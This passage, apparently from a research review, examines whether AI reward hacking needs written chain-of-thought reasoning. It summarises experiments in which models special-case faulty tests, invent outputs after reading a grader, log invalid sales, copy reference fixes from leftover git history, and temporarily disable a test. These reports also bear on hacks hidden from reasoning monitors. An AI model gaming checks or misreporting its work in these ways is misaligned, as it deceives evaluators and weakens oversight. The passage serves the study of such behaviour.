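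Newer models benefit from filler text, such as counting, without any special training. In Greenblatt's tests, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question worked about as well. When Opus 4.5 had no worked examples, five copies of the question raised its accuracy on the sums of facts from 64.7% to 84.7%. Repetition probably helps because a transformer reads from left to right, so it has already seen the whole question when it processes the second copy.

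*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied the internal activations of two open-weight models as they processed filler dots. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. When the task was to add two recalled facts, the researchers could read the first fact from the activations at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. On other tasks, copying the activations at the dots from one question into another pushed the model toward the other question's answer, which is good evidence that the model was using those activations.

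However, Brauer and colleagues found that filler dots work differently from a written solution. With the dots, intermediate results appeared in the same order, from earlier layers to later ones, as when the model answered in a single pass, but the computation was spread over more positions. With a real chain of thought, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

This fits the theory, because a dot is the same token whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Filler lets the network do more work in parallel but adds no depth. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows the difference on the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. In the simplified transformers covered by the proof, a written tally about as long as the string is enough,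 but a row of dots would have to be longer than any polynomial in the string's length.

The gains also vary by model and type of filler. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 11.2 points on nested arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplying four-digit numbers, but did not help Qwen3-235B on either task. Lists of animals or colors reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication to near zero, because the model began producing long outputs instead of short answers. In one test, filler still helped Qwen3-235B when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from using any information from the question, so extra work on the problem can't be the whole explanation. Even where filler helps, it adds much less than a real chain of thought does on the same problems.

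### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse scaling* means that a measure gets worse as a model gets more of some resource, in this case reasoning tokens. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested for it by varying how long models reasoned, and counted a fall in accuracy only if it exceeded two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

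On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the researchers found that accuracy stayed high as the reasoning grew longer. Longer reasoning had little effect even on tasks already known to cause errors in larger models. The researchers had to build new tasks to produce a drop in accuracy, which suggests that the problem is uncommon on ordinary benchmarks, though those benchmarks may not include the situations in which long reasoning goes wrong.

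Whether a task gains from chain of thought can also depend on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) examined models that answer questions about sound. Without further training, the model's accuracy collapsed as it reasoned for longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning left it erratic. When the developers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning and penalized needless length, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with a trace of only 35 to 40 tokens. The harm in that case came from how the model had learned to reason, not from the task.

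Turning reasoning off in a reward hacking experiment therefore won't always make the model less capable. If long reasoning was causing the model to fail at honest solutions, it may solve more tasks properly with reasoning off and have less reason to hack. The hack rate would then fall even if the model never needed written reasoning to hack.

### One-step and many-step hacks

Copying a leaked answer takes a single step, in which the model finds the answer in the prompt and repeats it. A forward pass is well suited to this search because attention compares many positions at once. As with the special case for 7 in `is_prime`, the model should still be able to carry out the hack with reasoning off. If the hack's rate changes anyway, the likely cause is a change in the model's propensity to use it, which the theory doesn't cover.

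A hack with many dependent steps should behave differently. Suppose that a multiple-choice grader contains this line, and that the prompt shows the contents of both tables:

```
correct = answers[order[question_id]]
```

To exploit the leak, the model must look up the question's ID in one table and use the result to look up the letter in another. Greenblatt's results suggest that a model like Opus 4.5 could do this without writing anything, especially if it sees the tables more than once. It would probably start to fail with five or six tables in a chain, and it might fail at three if it had to recall the entries from memory. Its hack rate with reasoning off should then drop to about the level of guessing. An experimenter can test this with hints that need several computing steps. Stronger models should manage more steps before the drop, so the experimenter has to measure the limit for each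 model instead of taking it from older work.

Side goals seem to follow the same pattern. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to output "N/A" if the product met a hidden condition. When the condition was that the product is odd, the model obeyed in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and it multiplied as accurately as before. This condition is easy to check because a product is odd only if both numbers end in an odd digit. When the condition was that four times the product leaves a remainder of 5 after division by 7, the model obeyed in only 0.3% of the relevant cases without filler and 1.2% with it. Because the model was following an instruction, these results are evidence of whether it can pursue a side goal, not whether it would choose to.

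If the answer is a program, the number of steps in a hack can overstate how much reasoning it needs. A model that must output a letter has to do the lookups itself, but one that submits code may be able to write `return answers[order[question_id]]` and let the computer do them. Even if the lookups went through fifty tables, the hack would need hardly any more reasoning, because the model only has to write the plan. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that models did best when an interpreter executed their plans. In coding tasks, the hacks that should depend on written reasoning are those in which the model has to work something out before it knows what to write, such as how several parts of an unfamiliar grader interact.

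The honest solution also has a serial depth, often greater than the hack's. On a hard programming problem with a visible expected value, turning reasoning off may leave the model unable to solve the problem but still able to copy the value. By the serial-depth argument, hacks should then make up a larger share of the runs that pass the tests. The hack rate across all runs could also rise if the model hacks whenever an honest solution looks too hard.

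## Hack rates with reasoning switched off

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested two Claude models in eight environments, with reasoning switched off and with two different reasoning budgets. Averaged over all eight environments, each model hacked at least as often with reasoning off as with either budget. This is good evidence that many simple hacks don't need a thinking block, but weaker evidence that they need no written reasoning at all, because in most of the environments the models could still reason in their replies.

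### The eight environments

The environments cover office work, coding and multiple-choice questions. The right-hand column of the table shows where a model could still reason in writing without a thinking block, as inferred from the published prompts.

| Environment | What counts as a hack | Room for written reasoning without a thinking block |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link to a feedback page more often for rude customers than for friendly ones | Very little, because the customer reads every message |
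| Email assistant | Hiding an email about a better email assistant more often than a similar email about a Slack assistant | The prompt tells the model to reason out loud first |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by logging an invalid sale | Text around each command, over several turns |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose file is empty | Text between commands, over up to 60 turns |
| Coding (easy problems and hard problems, counted as two environments) | Passing every unit test, including one that expects a wrong output | The prompt tells the model to think first, and code can contain comments |
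| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that, according to the prompt, will probably score highly | Anything before the final answer |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward | Anything before the final answer |

The sales environment puts the model under pressure to meet a quota. The model plays a sales agent who is $45,000 short on the last day of the quarter, and its instructions make the quota the top priority. Only one of the day's email threads contains a valid sale, worth $30,024, so the model has to log something it shouldn't to reach the quota. One customer wants to buy but is still waiting for the chief executive's approval. Another will sign only at a 21% discount, and the model has been told to avoid discounts above 10%.

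In the coding environments, the model gets three attempts at each problem and sees the tests' expected and actual outputs after a failed attempt. This feedback can replace some of the reasoning that a hack might otherwise need. In the `is_prime` problem, a model with only one attempt might have to think before it notices that the fifth test contradicts the specification. With three attempts, it could submit honest code, see that the test expected False for 7, and add the special case on its second try.

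Feedback from the environment can also take the place of written reasoning in data entry. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarize was missing. It opened the grading script, which checked only the format of the answers, and then invented a summary in that format. The output of each command was added to the context, so the model did not have to work out internally what the grader would accept.

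In the customer service and email environments, the hack rate is the difference between two conditions. For customer service, the researchers took the share of conversations with rude customers in which the model left out the link, subtracted the share for friendly customers, and counted any negative result as zero. A model that leaves out the link by accident equally often with both groups should therefore score about zero. Subtracting p_00 from p_10 corrects for accidents in the same way. The other six environments have no such baseline, so an accidental error can sometimes count as a hack.

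### Results at different levels of reasoning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning in six models, using either token budgets (2,480 and 16,000) or effort settings. All six hacked more often at high reasoning than at low, and the difference was largest for OpenAI's models. The error bars overlapped for three models, and the researchers call the overall effect "weakly positive".

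The agreement between the models is more persuasive than most of the individual differences. If the amount of reasoning made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of all six rates rising. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the models faced the same tasks, and a quirk of one task could have shifted several rates in the same direction.

For the Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, the researchers also turned reasoning off. Of the three conditions, this one had the highest hack rate, or tied for the highest, in both models. The rate was lower with a small reasoning budget and higher again with a large one. If written reasoning simply made hacking more likely, the rate should have been lowest with reasoning off.

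These averages combine environments with very different results. Every model had at least one environment in which more reasoning reduced its hack rate. Whether reasoning increased or reduced hacking in a given environment could also depend on the model. In sales, the Claude models hacked less when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hacked more. The average effect therefore depends on which tasks the researchers included. If the suite had contained several variations on the sales task, it might have shown that reasoning makes Claude hack less on average.

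Reasoning also seems to have a modest effect compared with instructions. When the researchers told models to skip any data-entry task they could not complete, the hack rate on data entry fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still hacked 7% of the time. Telling models not to use the specific exploit lowered the average hack rate of every model except Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low.

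### Why Claude might hack more without reasoning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that models may hack either on instinct or deliberately. Neither hypothesis fits the Claude results on its own, because instinctive hacking should fall steadily as the reasoning budget grows and deliberate hacking should rise steadily. A mixture of the two could produce the dip at the low budget. On `is_prime`, a model with reasoning off might special-case 7 because it can see the expected value. A few hundred tokens of reasoning might be enough for it to recall that the specification takes priority. With thousands of tokens, it might return repeatedly to the failing test and eventually justify an exception.

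This explanation is plausible, but average hack rates can't confirm it. Researchers would need to look at individual tasks and show that the hacks that disappear at a low budget differ in kind from those that appear at a high one.

The researchers suggest that, for these models, having no reasoning may differ in kind from having a little. Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 can both answer with or without extended thinking, and their training may have shaped the two modes differently. If so, going from no reasoning to 2,480 tokens changes more than the amount of text, so the three conditions don't lie on a single scale.

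Some of the extra hacks could also be careless mistakes. In the sales environment, a model that skims its email might log a sale without noticing that the customer still needs approval. That would count as a hack even if the model wasn't trying to reach the quota dishonestly. More reasoning should make such mistakes rarer, and the Claude models did hack less in the sales environment as they reasoned more.

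A stricter sales prompt provides some evidence against this explanation. It explicitly forbade each type of invalid sale and brought hack rates close to zero, so the models could evidently recognize invalid sales when told what to look for. However, the default prompt leaves out two of the four rules in the strict version, including the one against logging unconfirmed sales, so it did less to prevent careless mistakes. A good control would be to use the same emails with the quota already met, since any invalid sales the model still logged would probably be mistakes.

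Carelessness can't explain much in the coding environments, because a program is unlikely to produce the specific wrong output that a faulty test expects by accident. If anything, turning reasoning off should make hacking look rarer there. The model counts as hacking only if its code passes every test, and weaker code is more likely to special-case the faulty test but fail another, especially on hard problems. The researchers also had a language model check the final programs for special cases, which can catch hacks that the main measure misses.

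Models that reason could also behave better because they realize they are being tested. The researchers searched for text in which models mentioned that they might be in a test and found that they extremely rarely did. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the researchers had limited access to most models' reasoning, and a model might notice a test without writing it down.

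The biggest difficulty is that the "no reasoning" condition removed the thinking block but probably not all the written reasoning. The email prompt tells the model to "first reason out loud", and the coding prompt tells it to think before giving its code. Unless the researchers changed these prompts when they turned thinking off, Claude was following instructions if it wrote a short chain of thought in its reply. The multiple-choice prompts require only that the reply end with the answer, so Claude could write out its working there too. A high hack rate in these environments shows that the model didn't need extended thinking, but a few sentences of reasoning in the reply may still have contributed.

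The customer service setting comes closest to a test without any written reasoning, because a model could hardly tell a customer that it is leaving out the feedback link to avoid a bad rating. If the model still withholds the link selectively with thinking off, it is probably doing so without writing out the reason.

The result also comes from only two models, both released in 2025, which had the lowest average hack rates of all the models tested. Grok 4 had the highest, but the researchers left it out of this comparison because its reasoning effort isn't adjustable. Models that hack more often might respond differently to losing their thinking block.

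### The separate effect of training on reasoning

Training a model to reason can make it hack more, whether or not it writes a chain of thought on a particular run. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models, each consisting of a model and a version of it trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The reasoning-trained version had a higher hack rate in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would take a hack rate from 10% to 27%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding environments and 301% in the coding ones, perhaps because developers do so much of this training on code.

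Three of the pairs, from DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen, each consist of an ordinary model and a reasoning model. Any difference within a pair could come from the changed network, the longer written reasoning, or both. The researchers noticed that the reasoning models more often mentioned facts that make hacking possible, for example that they could score well in data entry without knowing what the task was. The researchers could not tell whether the ordinary models failed to consider these facts or considered them without writing them down.

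The fourth pair, two versions of OLMo 3, is more informative because both versions reason in writing. The earlier version had already learned to do so by imitating traces from other models. The hack rate still rose by 32% in the later version, so gaining a chain of thought doesn't explain the increase, though further training may have changed what the model wrote there. That training also included a stage of learning from preferences between responses, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole increase.

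Turning reasoning off at test time doesn't undo what the model learned in training. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic attributes Sonnet 3.7's habit of special-casing tests at least partly to training that rewarded special-casing. Such a habit could easily persist without the thinking block. The model may have needed written reasoning to discover the hack during training but no longer need it to repeat the hack.

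### Finding known exploits without reasoning

In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could come up with known exploits without reasoning. This tested the models' ability to find exploits rather than their tendency to use them, which is what hack rates measure. The test environments included the reward hacking benchmarks ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie, and datasets on scheming from the safety lab Apollo Research. The models almost always found the exploits.

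This result doesn't measure how often the models would use the exploits. UK AISI points out that a safety-trained model usually wouldn't hack in these environments. The result still helps interpret hack rates measured on the same tasks. If Sonnet 4.6 rarely hacked them with reasoning off, the likely reason would be a low propensity to hack, because the model can find the exploits without a chain of thought.

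GPT-4o-mini succeeded even though it is a small model from 2024 that was not trained to write long reasoning traces. An exploit it can find immediately must be quite simple. The test therefore shows mainly that common benchmarks contain easy exploits. It doesn't establish whether newer models could find a complicated one without writing out their reasoning.

Finding an exploit can also be much easier than carrying it out. In a large, unfamiliar codebase, a model might quickly guess that it could tamper with the grader, then need many steps to find the relevant code and change it without breaking anything else. For `is_prime`, by contrast, a model that knows to special-case 7 has little left to do.

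UK AISI ran this test to find out when models might learn to hack without mentioning it in their reasoning. In its own experiments, models that learned to hack were more likely to leave the hack out of their chain of thought if training also penalized them for drifting away from the original model. Rewarding a hack should also preserve the written reasoning behind it, but only if the hack requires that reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom suggest measuring how hard different kinds of hack are to find and carry out, because many could stop depending on written reasoning once models pass a certain level of ability.

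### Following a hint to the answer

Multiple-choice questions let researchers remove written reasoning much more thoroughly. Bürger and colleagues used questions from the MMLU exam with a hint added to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is A." To switch reasoning off, they started the model's reply with "The final answer is:" and read the probability of each option from the next token, which left no room for written reasoning. With reasoning on, they sampled many complete responses to each question and counted how often the model chose the hinted option.

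With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models chose the hinted answer much less often than with it off, and the Gemma 4 models chose it equally often or less often. Written reasoning therefore isn't necessary for following a hint. The drop in Qwen3 makes sense, since a model that works through a question can reach its own answer and notice that the hint is wrong.

However, following a hint isn't quite the same as hacking. In the revealed-score environment that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, the prompt states that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer. A model that can work out the right answer must then choose between being correct and scoring highly. With a hint such as "I think the answer is A," a model that is unsure of the answer may take the hint as evidence. Qwen3's lower rate with reasoning on may therefore reflect fewer mistakes rather than less hacking.

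Turning reasoning off could raise the rate of a real hack just by making honest solutions harder to find. Researchers who report a higher hack rate without reasoning should also report how often the model solves the same tasks when there is no loophole.

Averaging over questions can also hide exceptions. On some questions, mentioned earlier, two of the smaller models followed the hint almost only when reasoning was on.

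### Learning to hack with and without a chain of thought

Written reasoning might affect how a model learns a hack even if the model can later carry it out without writing any reasoning. Testing this requires training separate models instead of switching reasoning off in a finished one. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one to write a long chain of thought before each response and the other on the same kind of examples with the reasoning removed.

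Both then went through reinforcement learning on everyday requests, such as writing emails and making plans. Their score came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. To create a loophole, the researchers added a bonus whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The bonus was worth half a standard deviation of the reward model's scores. They then tracked how many responses contained the word:

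| Training step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking model learned to say "absolutely" much sooner, even though it used the word less often at the beginning. By step 100, the difference had almost disappeared. The hack would therefore seem to depend heavily on written reasoning if the models were compared at step 70, but not at all if they were compared at step 100. Any language model can say "absolutely" without planning to, so the chain of thought can't have been necessary for the hack. It apparently made training find the hack faster, though the experiment doesn't show how.

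Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for hacks they had not planted. They compared each model's responses before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, without the bonus, and counted four features that often raise a reward model's score. Responses grew by about the same amount, 166 words without thinking and 170 with it. The model without thinking added more bullet points, an average of 6.83 per response compared with 3.10 for the thinking model. The share of responses containing self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response", rose by 21.7 percentage points with thinking and 11.4 without. The share with closing lines designed to keep the user talking rose by 23.2 points with thinking and 17.6 without.

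These features are only signs of reward hacking, since bullet points can make an answer clearer and a closing question is sometimes useful. Still, the two models learned different ways to raise their scores. Counting only bullet points would suggest that thinking reduces hacking, while counting only self-praise would suggest the opposite. An experimenter who turns reasoning off should therefore record which hacks the model uses as well as how many, because one kind of hack can replace another without changing the total.

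## Reasoning budgets in agents that work over many turns

An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it submits its work. Each repetition is a turn, and the software that runs the commands is the harness. A reasoning budget applies at every turn, so lowering it changes what the agent does and sees as well as how much it writes. If an agent hacks less often with a lower budget, it may lack the reasoning that the hack requires, or it may never have opened the file that contains the loophole.

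### What the effort setting changes

Researchers who study the strongest current agents usually have to vary the effort setting because they can't turn thinking off. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Effort*, the setting affects both thinking and tool calls, which are commands the model passes to the harness, for example to open a file or run the tests. Anthropic notes that Claude tends to make fewer calls and act without preamble at lower levels, while at higher levels it may explain its plan first. Low effort can therefore also remove written plans from the agent's messages.

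Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, adds that effort controls how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work and how far it gets before returning to the user. The model learned in training how to behave at each level, so changing the setting could change the hack rate even if the thinking text had no effect.

These side effects can be large. The agents in *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) had four hours to improve a method for training AI models. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran at its highest effort setting instead of its lowest, the median number of evaluations rose from 4 to 16 and the median number of edited lines rose from 18 to 246. Across the benchmark, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm rose from 8.0% to 64.0%, so the agents were attempting different kinds of changes at different effort settings.

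Turning reasoning off can break this trend and increase the number of steps. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that, on tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 5.4 model calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, apparently because it made up for the missing thinking with more steps. An agent without reasoning can therefore have about four times as many chances to run into a loophole as one at low effort.

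### Work written outside the trace

An agent with reasoning off still writes a lot of text. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) counted the tokens that agents produced on five workloads. Thinking made up 45.8% to 67.6% of a Gemma model's output when it was on, and tool calls made up 87.8% to 98.2% of the output of the version without thinking. A tool call may be a bare command to open a file or a long script with comments explaining every line, so these counts don't show how much of the text was reasoning.

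Files give an agent a memory that survives from one turn to the next. An agent working on `is_prime` could run this command and read the note several turns later:

```
echo "test 5 contradicts the spec: special-case 7" >> notes.txt
```

An agent could also write a script that tries many candidate solutions and reports which ones pass, replacing some of its reasoning with computation.

Agents sometimes use spare tools as scratchpads. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a second command shell, falsely described as private and unrecorded, to see whether cheating would move there. None of it did, but the model used the shell as a scratchpad in 7 of 60 runs, mainly to run brute-force searches and read the tests. These agents could presumably also think in the ordinary way, so they would have had more reason to use a scratchpad with thinking off.

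Some settings remove only part of the thinking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a mode, `between_tools`, that lets it respond without thinking first, but the name indicates that the model can still think between tool calls. In a thirty-turn task, the thinking between calls could be most of the total.

### Retrieving the reference fix

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark built from real issues in software projects. An agent receives a description of an issue and the code from before the developers resolved it, and hidden tests check the agent's patch. The developers have already solved each task, and in the original setup the agent can find their solution.

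The project's Git history contains the reference fix. Git, which most projects use to track changes, stores each version as a commit, a snapshot of the files with a message. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original setup resets the project to the version before the fix but doesn't strip the history. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that a reset only moves the pointer that marks the current version and leaves the later commits in storage. An agent can list those commits, find the reference fix and copy it.

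Sun and colleagues ran eight models on 44 of these tasks, once at each effort level. They then repeated the runs in a corrected environment, where they removed the git history, kept the starting files, and blocked the network except for approved sources of software packages. They were following a method that Jain had used at the coding company Cursor and described in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

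In the original environment, GPT-5.6 Sol read the commit with the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh", the highest setting the researchers used for it. In the corrected environment, network restrictions blocked every attempt to look up answers online, but the model still tried on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. Its solve rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% (34 tasks) to 59.1% (26 tasks).

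All eight models solved fewer tasks in the corrected environment at their highest setting, with drops of 11.4 to 29.5 percentage points. Five of the drops were statistically significant individually. If the correction made no difference, all eight rates would move in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

Reading the fix often made no difference to whether GPT-5.6 Sol solved the task. The model read it on 33 of the 44 tasks at xhigh, but only 8 tasks changed from solved to unsolved when the history was removed. In one task from the Open Library project, the model could have passed without the fix. With reasoning off, it solved the issue from the description and code in 15 calls. At xhigh it did the same work, then listed the project's history, found the fix, overwrote its own file with the official one and confirmed that the two matched byte for byte.

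How much of this counts as reward hacking is also debatable, since a human developer might reasonably look through a project's history. Gui counts only searches aimed at the answer as hacking, and treats routine browsing as honest even if it reveals later commits. This distinction helps interpret the effect of effort, because a more thorough agent will come across more fixes without looking for them.

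Six of the models ran both with reasoning off and at low effort. Subtracting their scores in the corrected environment from those in the original gives a rough measure of how much each gained from the leaks. The table shows the difference in tasks solved, out of 44:

| Model | Reasoning off | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | −4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −3 | 3 | 5 |
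| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | −1 | 13 |
| Inkling | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 23 | −2 | 48 |

The individual differences are noisy because each model attempted each task only once. Taken together, the models gained nothing from the leaks at low effort but seem to have gained something with reasoning off. This pattern resembles the dip at low budgets that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in two Claude models. If the gain is real, agents can retrieve fixes without a thinking block, perhaps because they take more steps without one. The measure is indirect, though, since the corrected environment also blocks honest uses of the internet.

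### Reasoning or opportunity

Higher effort could increase retrieval by giving the agent more reasoning with which to plan it, or just more chances to come across the fix. The number of calls gives a rough check on the second explanation. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, it averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. If every call had the same chance of leading to the fix, the extra calls would raise the retrieval rate from 15.9% to about 28%. The actual rate at xhigh was 75.0%, so extra calls of the same kind can't explain most of the rise.

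However, the extra calls were partly of a different kind. Sun and colleagues labeled the steps in a sample of runs and found that all eight models checked their work more at high effort on the corrected tasks, whether or not they passed. In the Open Library example, the model found the fix after it had done the honest work, when a less thorough agent might already have submitted. Checking can therefore create opportunities that counting calls would not reveal.

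The blocked attempts to search online are harder to attribute to chance, because an agent has to choose to look for an answer on the internet. Higher effort evidently changed the strategy, but it might have done so through the model's written reasoning or through habits of thoroughness that the model learned to associate with the effort setting during training. Sun and colleagues varied the setting as a whole, so we can't separate these explanations using their results.

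Retrieval does not always rise steadily with effort, either. Jain compared Claude Opus 4.8's scores on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, in a standard and a sealed environment. The gap was 5.2 points at low effort, 4.0 at medium, 3.8 at high, 8.2 at xhigh and 9.1 at max.

In one of Jain's cases, the hack depended on both a clue and an inference. An agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data, and began by trying to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution. Lower effort could have prevented the hack if the agent had skipped the attempt to reproduce the bug or had not drawn the inference.

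### Cheating by the fourth turn

In Ghosh's data, at least one kind of hack did not come mostly at the end of long runs, after many failures, which suggests that effort does not affect this kind of hacking by keeping the agent going. He ran three Claude 5.5 models on tasks from Zhong and colleagues' benchmark in which one test expects a wrong value, as in `is_prime`. The agents could read and write files, run commands and submit up to three times, within a limit of 30 turns.

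Ghosh analyzed 55 cheats and 305 runs without a cheat. Every cheat was a special case in the solution. The median cheat came at turn 4, and half came between turn 3 and about turn 5. In 16 of the 55, the agent wrote the special case into its first implementation, before running any tests.

Earlier failures didn't predict cheating either. In random pairs of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run had the longer streak of failed tests about 52% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. In a second set of runs the figure was 63%, but the margin of error included 50%. Ghosh did this analysis after seeing the main results and labels it exploratory.

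Failures may still have had an effect, and a single one may be enough to prompt cheating. In 39 of the 55 cheats, the agent had seen at least one failed test run before it wrote the special case. Honest agents on these tasks also see failures, because no correct program can pass, so the comparison tests only whether a longer streak of failures makes cheating more likely.

Early cheating is good evidence that the agent did not turn to this hack after a long process of trial and frustration. It also limits how much opportunity can matter, since the faulty test is in a file that the agent opens almost at once, and an agent at low effort would probably find it just as easily.

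An agent that cheats in an early turn could still have deliberated at length before its first edit, because Ghosh left thinking at its default setting and allowed each response up to 16,000 tokens. The record doesn't include the thinking, and Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no other text. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agent named the special case in all 55 cheats, but that shows only that it could recognize the special case afterwards. The timing data are therefore compatible with either a careful written plan or no plan at all. Repeating the runs with thinking off would help, and should be possible with Haiku 5.5, although Haiku rarely cheated.

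Gui found a different pattern on harder tasks. He gave eight models 20 problems from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, after removing the later commits and blocking network access. Nearly every model still tried to recover the fix, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and attempts were rare on easy problems. The results probably differ from Ghosh's because a hidden fix takes more effort to find than a faulty test in plain view, so it is worth looking for only when the honest approach seems stuck.

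In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its thinking that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository, then searched for it in several places. Gui interprets such searches as a shortcut models learned in training environments that leaked their answers. If so, the search may be a habit that needs little deliberation, even in a model that writes out its reasons.

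### Longer chains of linked steps

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) varied task length instead of the effort setting. He tested 13 models on workflows such as cleaning a dataset, training a model on it and evaluating the result. The workflows chained together up to seven steps, each relying on the output of earlier ones. An agent could hack by, for example, copying answers from a stray metadata file or inventing the results of a step it had skipped.

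Exploit rates were low in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then leveled off or fell slightly at six and seven. Thaman attributes the jump to the structure of the tasks. In the first four steps, agents can check their own output, for instance by counting rows. The fifth step is the first that the grader judges on data the agent can't see. Thaman argues that this makes shortcuts more tempting, because the agent can no longer confirm that honest work will pass.

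This explanation fits the position of the jump, which appears in all four families of tasks. However, Thaman also built chains from much smaller tasks, such as validating email addresses, and reports that they reproduce the trend at lower rates. Those tasks have no obvious switch to hidden data at the fifth step, so length itself may matter too, since a longer chain offers more places to hack. If each step carried an independent 1% chance of an exploit, about 7% of seven-step chains would contain one. There were also only five chains per model at each length, so one exploit more or less changes a model's rate by 20 percentage points. Comparing the fifth step on its own with the same step at the end of a chain would test the explanation better.

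Thaman's harder versions of the tasks add data, decoys and tighter limits but leave the same exploits open, so honest work gets harder while the loophole stays available. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models hacked more often. The hack rate of OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Here too the agents had more turns in which to hack, so difficulty may not explain the whole increase.

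Thaman did not vary the amount of reasoning, so his results can't show whether the hacks depended on it. In models with visible traces, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, but an agent can write a rationale without needing it to carry out the exploit.

### What to hold constant

An agent's run depends jointly on the task, model, prompt, effort setting, harness and environment (*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, 2026). An experiment on written reasoning should vary only the reasoning, but this is difficult because the reasoning affects everything the agent does next.

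Giving every run the same maximum number of turns helps, but the limit will cut off more runs in the slower condition. In Ghosh's baseline runs, 117 of 570 reached the limit. Researchers can learn more by recording when each hack occurs and comparing the share of runs that have hacked by turn 5, turn 10 and so on. That way, an agent that takes four times as many turns without reasoning doesn't look more prone to hacking just because it had more turns in which to hack.

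The important thing about tool calls is whether any of them reach the loophole. Comparing only the runs in which the agent found it can mislead, because the low-effort agents that found it may have been unusually thorough. Showing the loophole to every agent is safer. For `is_prime`, the harness could print all five tests in the first message, and for SWE-Bench Pro it could print the list of commits, including the fix. Any remaining difference in hack rates then can't come from a failure to find the loophole.

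Both conditions also need the same files, permissions and network access. The files will diverge once the agents start editing, but an experimenter can start both conditions from copies of the same half-finished run, for example just after the first failed test. The copied history may contain thinking from earlier turns. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that agents performed better when the harness kept such thinking in the context than when it removed it. If the reasoning-off condition's context includes earlier thinking, the agent can still use written reasoning, so the experimenter should remove that thinking or start from a run that had none.

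Text outside the trace is the hardest part to control. Banning comments and scratch files would change the prompt and might damage the agent's honest work. Researchers can instead log everything the agent writes and mark any passage that plans the hack before the agent carries it out. If such plans become more common in comments and notes when thinking is off, an unchanged hack rate is weak evidence about whether the hack needs written reasoning. The log has to cover every call, because the final files may not show what happened. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet disabled the impossible test, ran the test file and restored the original in its next call.

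## Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer

Truncation shows how early in a finished trace the model could have given the same answer or earned the same reward. Researchers first used the method to test whether models rely on their chains of thought at all, and later to detect reward hacks that the written reasoning never mentions. An early reward is good evidence that the model did not need the rest of the trace to earn it. It is much weaker evidence that the model hacked, or that it ignored what it went on to write.

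### Early answering

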